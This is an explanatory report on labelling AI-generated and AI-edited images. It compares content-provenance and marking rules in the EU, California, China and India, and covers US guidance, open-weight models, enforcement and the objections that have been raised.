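A label for a partly edited picture should give the extent of the change, since people tend to assume the worst when they see "AI". A short version could read:

> Photograph. The editing program recorded that AI filled the lower left corner.

This sentence attributes the statement to the program, so viewers can see that it is a record, not a platform's judgment of the picture. It also leaves the status of the rest of the photograph unchanged.

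A label should also give the reason for any doubt. A signed record, a watermark, a creator's own disclosure and a detector's estimate can all lead to the same "AI info" badge, but they fail in different ways. If the label came from a detector, viewers need to know that it can be wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using simulations to design behavioural experiments, includes a design that would test such a warning. Half of the respondents would be told that a platform's AI labels can be wrong in both directions. All respondents would then rate the accuracy and trustworthiness of the same four posts and say how willing they are to share them.

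If a file's provenance record is faulty, the label has to make clear that the fault is in the record, not the picture. "This file's history is incomplete" is less likely to mislead than a red icon. Many participants in Feng and colleagues' study asked for stronger colours, such as green for trustworthy and red for untrustworthy. The researchers suggest that early versions might use no colour, because a perfect or broken record doesn't show whether an image is a deceptive composite or an honest photograph.

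The hardest thing for a label to convey is whether an edit matters. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should reflect this as well as describe technical changes. Feng and colleagues give the example of a picture of the French football team at the presidential palace after the 2018 World Cup. It appeared to show Black players only in the second row, which led to accusations of racism, but someone had cropped out the front row, where there were other Black players. A "cropped" label would have been accurate but of little use, whereas a thumbnail of the original would have shown the missing players.

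## What do governments now require or advise?

The laws in force by late 2026 mostly require the makers of AI tools to mark their output in a form that software can read. Some also require a label that people can see, and a few put duties on the platforms where the content appears. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although its security agencies recommend Content Credentials. No government yet requires a label that shows whether an edit matters.

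### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four transparency duties. Two apply to providers, who make AI systems available, and two to deployers, who use them (DLA Piper, 2026). The rules for synthetic content include one duty for providers and one for deployers.

Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the input substantially unchanged. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* also excludes source code and short strings of numbers or letters.

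Deployers have to tell people when they publish a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A European ministry that posted the altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival would probably have had to label it visibly. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rules are looser for satire and fiction. People who use AI privately, with no professional purpose, don't count as deployers, so someone who posts a fake for fun has no duty to label it.

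Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generators that were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The Council and Parliament agreed on that deadline while negotiating the Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act. The Commission had proposed February 2027. Deployers got no extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

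Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve or display marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. This gives regulators some leverage, but a social network can still delete a mark that a provider has correctly added to a picture.

The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

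In their first draft, from December 2025, the experts argued that no single marking technique was enough to satisfy the Act. The second draft, from March 2026, asked for digitally signed metadata together with an invisible watermark, and left fingerprinting and logging optional. The drafts also asked providers to offer a free way to check content for their marks, and to keep marks already present in material that users upload. If editing tools consistently kept these marks, they would prevent some of the conflicts between manifests and watermarks that Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated.

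### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It was originally due to start in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the date to August. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that the state chose the date to match the EU's. The chairs of the European working group on marking said the Californian law had helped them define their own rules, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

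The two sets of rules diverged about eight weeks later, on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect. The Act had covered only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any that are publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

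Providers must put a hidden record, which the law calls a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems make or alter, but not in text. The record must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can hold these details itself or link to a permanent website that does. As far as is technically feasible, it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and it must work with recognised industry standards. Providers must also give people a free tool that checks for the record, though they can now use someone else's tool.

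SB 1000 exempts "minor modifications", which in the June version of the bill included changes to brightness and colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping and removing noise. The exemption should spare photographers some of the false alarms that Meta's "Made with AI" label caused. But the crop that removed the Black players from the front row of the French team's photograph would also count as minor if an AI tool had made it.

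The legislature also dropped the visible label. Before September, providers had to let users add one to their content. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, *SB 1000* (2026). Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels made people believe unlabelled pictures only slightly more, so the evidence for Becker's concern is weaker than he suggests, at least when labels are accurate and common. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored the 2025 amendment, objected that visible labels are the most accessible way for people to learn where content came from.

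**Platforms.** From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must show users whether any exists, which AI system or device it names, and whether a digital signature is available. They must also let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link. Platforms may not knowingly strip such data or signatures where keeping them is technically feasible. All eight services in The Washington Post's test removed the credential, so large platforms that still do this will have to stop or show that keeping it isn't feasible. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) lists a further bill, AB 2713, which also requires large platforms to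 let users inspect the data.

These rules leave some large gaps. The Act doesn't count news websites or delivery networks as platforms, although many records disappear there. The 2025 text also doesn't expressly require a platform to check a signature. A platform could copy the manifest into an information panel beside a compressed picture. Viewers could then read the record but couldn't test whether it belonged to the picture.

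Makers must ensure that cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 2028 embed the maker's name, the model and version, and the time by default. Owners can turn this off, whereas C2PA advises that people should opt in. The Act doesn't require devices to record their location or owner, which limits the privacy risk. Apple's Reference Image would not meet the duty in its current form, because owners have to select it before taking a picture.

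Violators of California's Act face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers. A year of continuous violation would cost at least $1.8 million. The Act leaves unclear whether a court could raise the amount by also treating each unmarked picture as a separate violation. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

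### China and India

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued by four government agencies, have been in force since 1 September 2025. Unlike Article 50, they make the service that generates the content responsible for both kinds of mark. The service must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, such as a realistic face or an imitated voice. It must also add a metadata record to the file, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The agencies encourage watermarks but don't require them.

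An accompanying mandatory standard specifies the details. For example, the text of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, so a picture whose shorter side is 1,000 pixels needs lettering at least 50 pixels high. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the service may provide it after telling the user about their responsibilities, but it must keep a log for at least six months.

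Chinese platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload, and their labels reflect how strong the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that declares AI | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but signs of AI generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

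This distinction is more informative than Meta's single "AI info" label. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the marks, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own, and the authorities rely on existing laws.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendments cover audio and visual content that people could mistake for a real person or event, with exceptions for routine editing. Services that let users make such content must label it prominently. They must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, as far as is technically feasible, with an identifier for the service. They may not let users remove the label or the embedded information.

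Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic content. The main penalty is that a company that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post. This could cost the company far more than a fixed fine, but only if somebody sues or prosecutes.

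### Advice from Washington

The best-known federal document on Content Credentials is guidance that the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British partners published in January 2025. It is not binding, and the agencies state that they offer only "information and guidance". It recommends that organisations, especially those that run or supply national security systems, prepare to use the standard.

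As a first step, they advise organisations to stop losing metadata in their own systems and when exchanging files with suppliers. They also advise keeping original media in secure, preferably read-only storage, so that staff can later compare suspicious copies with the originals. They suggest uses beyond journalism, such as crime-scene photographs, satellite images, scientific figures and national archives. The advice is sensible, and an agency can follow much of it before buying a signing tool.

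Parts of the guidance are out of date. The agencies mentioned a "do not train" tag for AI developers, which C2PA had already dropped. They also expected an ISO standard soon, but C2PA had not announced one by July 2026.

Congress has imposed few binding requirements. The defence authorisation act for 2024 required the Pentagon to run a pilot project on provenance for its official photographs and video. A broader Senate bill, the COPIED Act, would direct NIST to develop standards, require AI toolmakers to let users attach provenance information, and prohibit people from removing it to deceive. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but it has not become law. Executive Order 14110 might have led to rules for federal agencies, but Trump revoked it.

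State laws may also face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. While Newsom was deciding on the September bills, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

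### The binding rules compared

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI | Providers of generative AI open to Californians | AI services offered to the public | Services that let users make realistic synthetic media |
| Covers text? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Machine-readable mark | Required | Required | Required | Required where feasible |
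| Visible or audible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text; the deployer's duty | Not required | Where content could confuse the public | Required |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Must detect, show and keep records from 2027 | Must check metadata and label | Large networks must ask uploaders, check and label |
| Cameras | No duty | From 2028 | No duty | No duty |
| In force | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
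| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Under existing laws | Possible loss of protection from liability |

### Would a Content Credential be enough?

Suppose a company offers an image generator in all four places, and a customer uses it to make a picture of two presidents on a red carpet. The company signs the file with a Content Credential that records which generator was used and that the image is AI-generated, but it adds no watermark or visible label.

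Under EU rules, a credential is hard to call robust because a screenshot removes it, though it is machine-readable and follows an open standard. A company that uses only credentials could argue that nothing better is technically feasible. That would be difficult for pictures, since Google and OpenAI already combine credentials with watermarks on a large scale, but easier for text, where both kinds of mark are more fragile. A company that follows the approach in the drafts of the code would add a watermark anyway.

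All the details California requires fit in a manifest, but a manifest can be removed. Durable Content Credentials come closer to meeting the law, which allows the hidden record to link to details stored elsewhere. But the Assembly committee's analysis describes watermarks as relatively easy to strip with screenshots and editing programs. If that is right, no current method is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as the law requires, and companies will depend on the exception for technical feasibility. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* quotes the legislature's finding in SB 1000 that "AI provenance technology is still developing".

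In China the credential would not be enough, because the mandatory standard defines its own metadata field. The company would have to add that field too, and a realistic picture of two presidents would need a visible label. India's metadata rule is looser, and a Content Credential could plausibly satisfy it, but the picture would still need a prominent label.

The company can satisfy all four by combining a Content Credential, a watermark, the Chinese field and a visible label. These don't conflict as long as the company signs the file last.

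### Models that anyone can download

The rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to run. If a developer releases an image model with software that signs and watermarks each picture, a user can download it, delete the few lines of code that do this, and generate unmarked pictures on his own computer. Like other open-source tools, a local copy also can't easily produce a trusted credential.

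The EU exempts many open-source AI systems from the AI Act, but not from Article 50, which therefore applies to a developer who offers a complete system. A developer who publishes only the weights may be able to argue that she supplies a model and that whoever builds an application on it is the provider. A user who deletes the marking code for private use is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. In the first draft of the code of practice, the experts proposed that developers train a mark into the weights, so that deleting the marking code would not remove it. This would stop casual users from removing the mark, though someone with enough skill might weaken it by training the model further.

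California used to require a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the marks, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. Under SB 1000, a provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled them has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. The process can take a week. If the licensee doesn't report or doesn't comply, the provider has to tell the state's attorney general.

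This may work between companies with contracts, but it does little about anonymous downloads, because the provider doesn't know who the user is and has no duty to investigate.

From 2027, the 2025 amendment bars sites that host generative AI for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. How strict this is depends on what counts as a system. A file of weights places no disclosures on its own unless the developer trained a mark into it, so a strict reading could force sites to remove most open image models. On a lenient reading, it would be enough for the developer to include marking software, even if users can delete it. SB 1000 makes the question more pressing because small size no longer exempts a model, even a hobbyist's with fifty users.

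China's ban on maliciously removing marks applies directly to users, at least on paper. In India, someone who runs a model at home uses no intermediary, so the duty to mark would not apply until they upload the picture to a large social network and have to declare it. In all four places, the rules work better against companies than against a determined individual.

### Enforcement so far

China appears to have enforced its rules the most. In February 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of more than 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures don't measure how much unlabelled content remains. Because they count posts and accounts, they are also little evidence of whether AI services write the required metadata.

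No fine under Article 50 or California's Act appears to have been made public by the end of October 2026. That is unsurprising because older systems in the EU still had until December to comply, and California had replaced many of its rules two months after they took effect. In California, only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue over violations, so a photographer whose credentials a platform deletes will have to persuade one of them to act.

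The first informative cases will probably concern platforms, because regulators can upload a signed file, download it and check whether the record is still there, as journalists have already done. Proving that a provider's watermark was less robust than technically feasible would require expert evidence on what other methods could have achieved.

### Objections and what lawmakers did about them

TechNet, an American technology trade group, broadly supported SB 1000 but wanted an exemption for sales to businesses, arguing that a provider could be liable for content it neither knew about nor controlled. It also objected that the June version left model developers to police their customers. The Act partly addresses this by saying that providers need not monitor licensees, but they must still send notices and report those who don't comply. In Europe, the Omnibus gave existing generators four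 extra months. Neither change helps small developers much, because California also removed the size threshold.

Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as motor neurone disease speak with synthetic voices. Marking their words as AI-generated could misrepresent human speech and disclose a disability. Becker feared that an exemption would become a loophole, so he first proposed that the hidden record should state whether a system was mainly assistive technology. That would have addressed the worry about misrepresentation but made the disclosure of disability worse. The final law postpones the conflict until 2029 by exempting assistive systems and delaying the required statement until then. Falsely claiming the exemption carries a $50,000 penalty.

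**Privacy and free expression.** Masnick and WITNESS have warned that marking rules could expose journalists and their sources. California now forbids providers to demand more personal information than they need to comply, and the checking tool generally may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned consents. These protections are stronger than C2PA's recommendations because a prosecutor can enforce them. But each picture must have a unique identifier, which a provider that keeps account records may be able to connect to a customer. A court could then order the provider to disclose the customer's name.

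In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected mainly to a different part of the amendment, which cut the time for obeying official takedown orders from 36 hours to three. It argued that such short deadlines rule out human review and push platforms to remove too much. The government kept the deadline but dropped a draft requirement that a label cover at least 10% of a picture, after companies complained that this was impractical.

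Mandatory labels can also conflict with free speech law. The Assembly committee notes that litigation has blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, including one that required platforms to remove or label the deepfakes. A hidden record that a toolmaker adds may be easier to defend in court than a notice that a speaker must display, but viewers will see the record only if platforms follow the 2027 rules.
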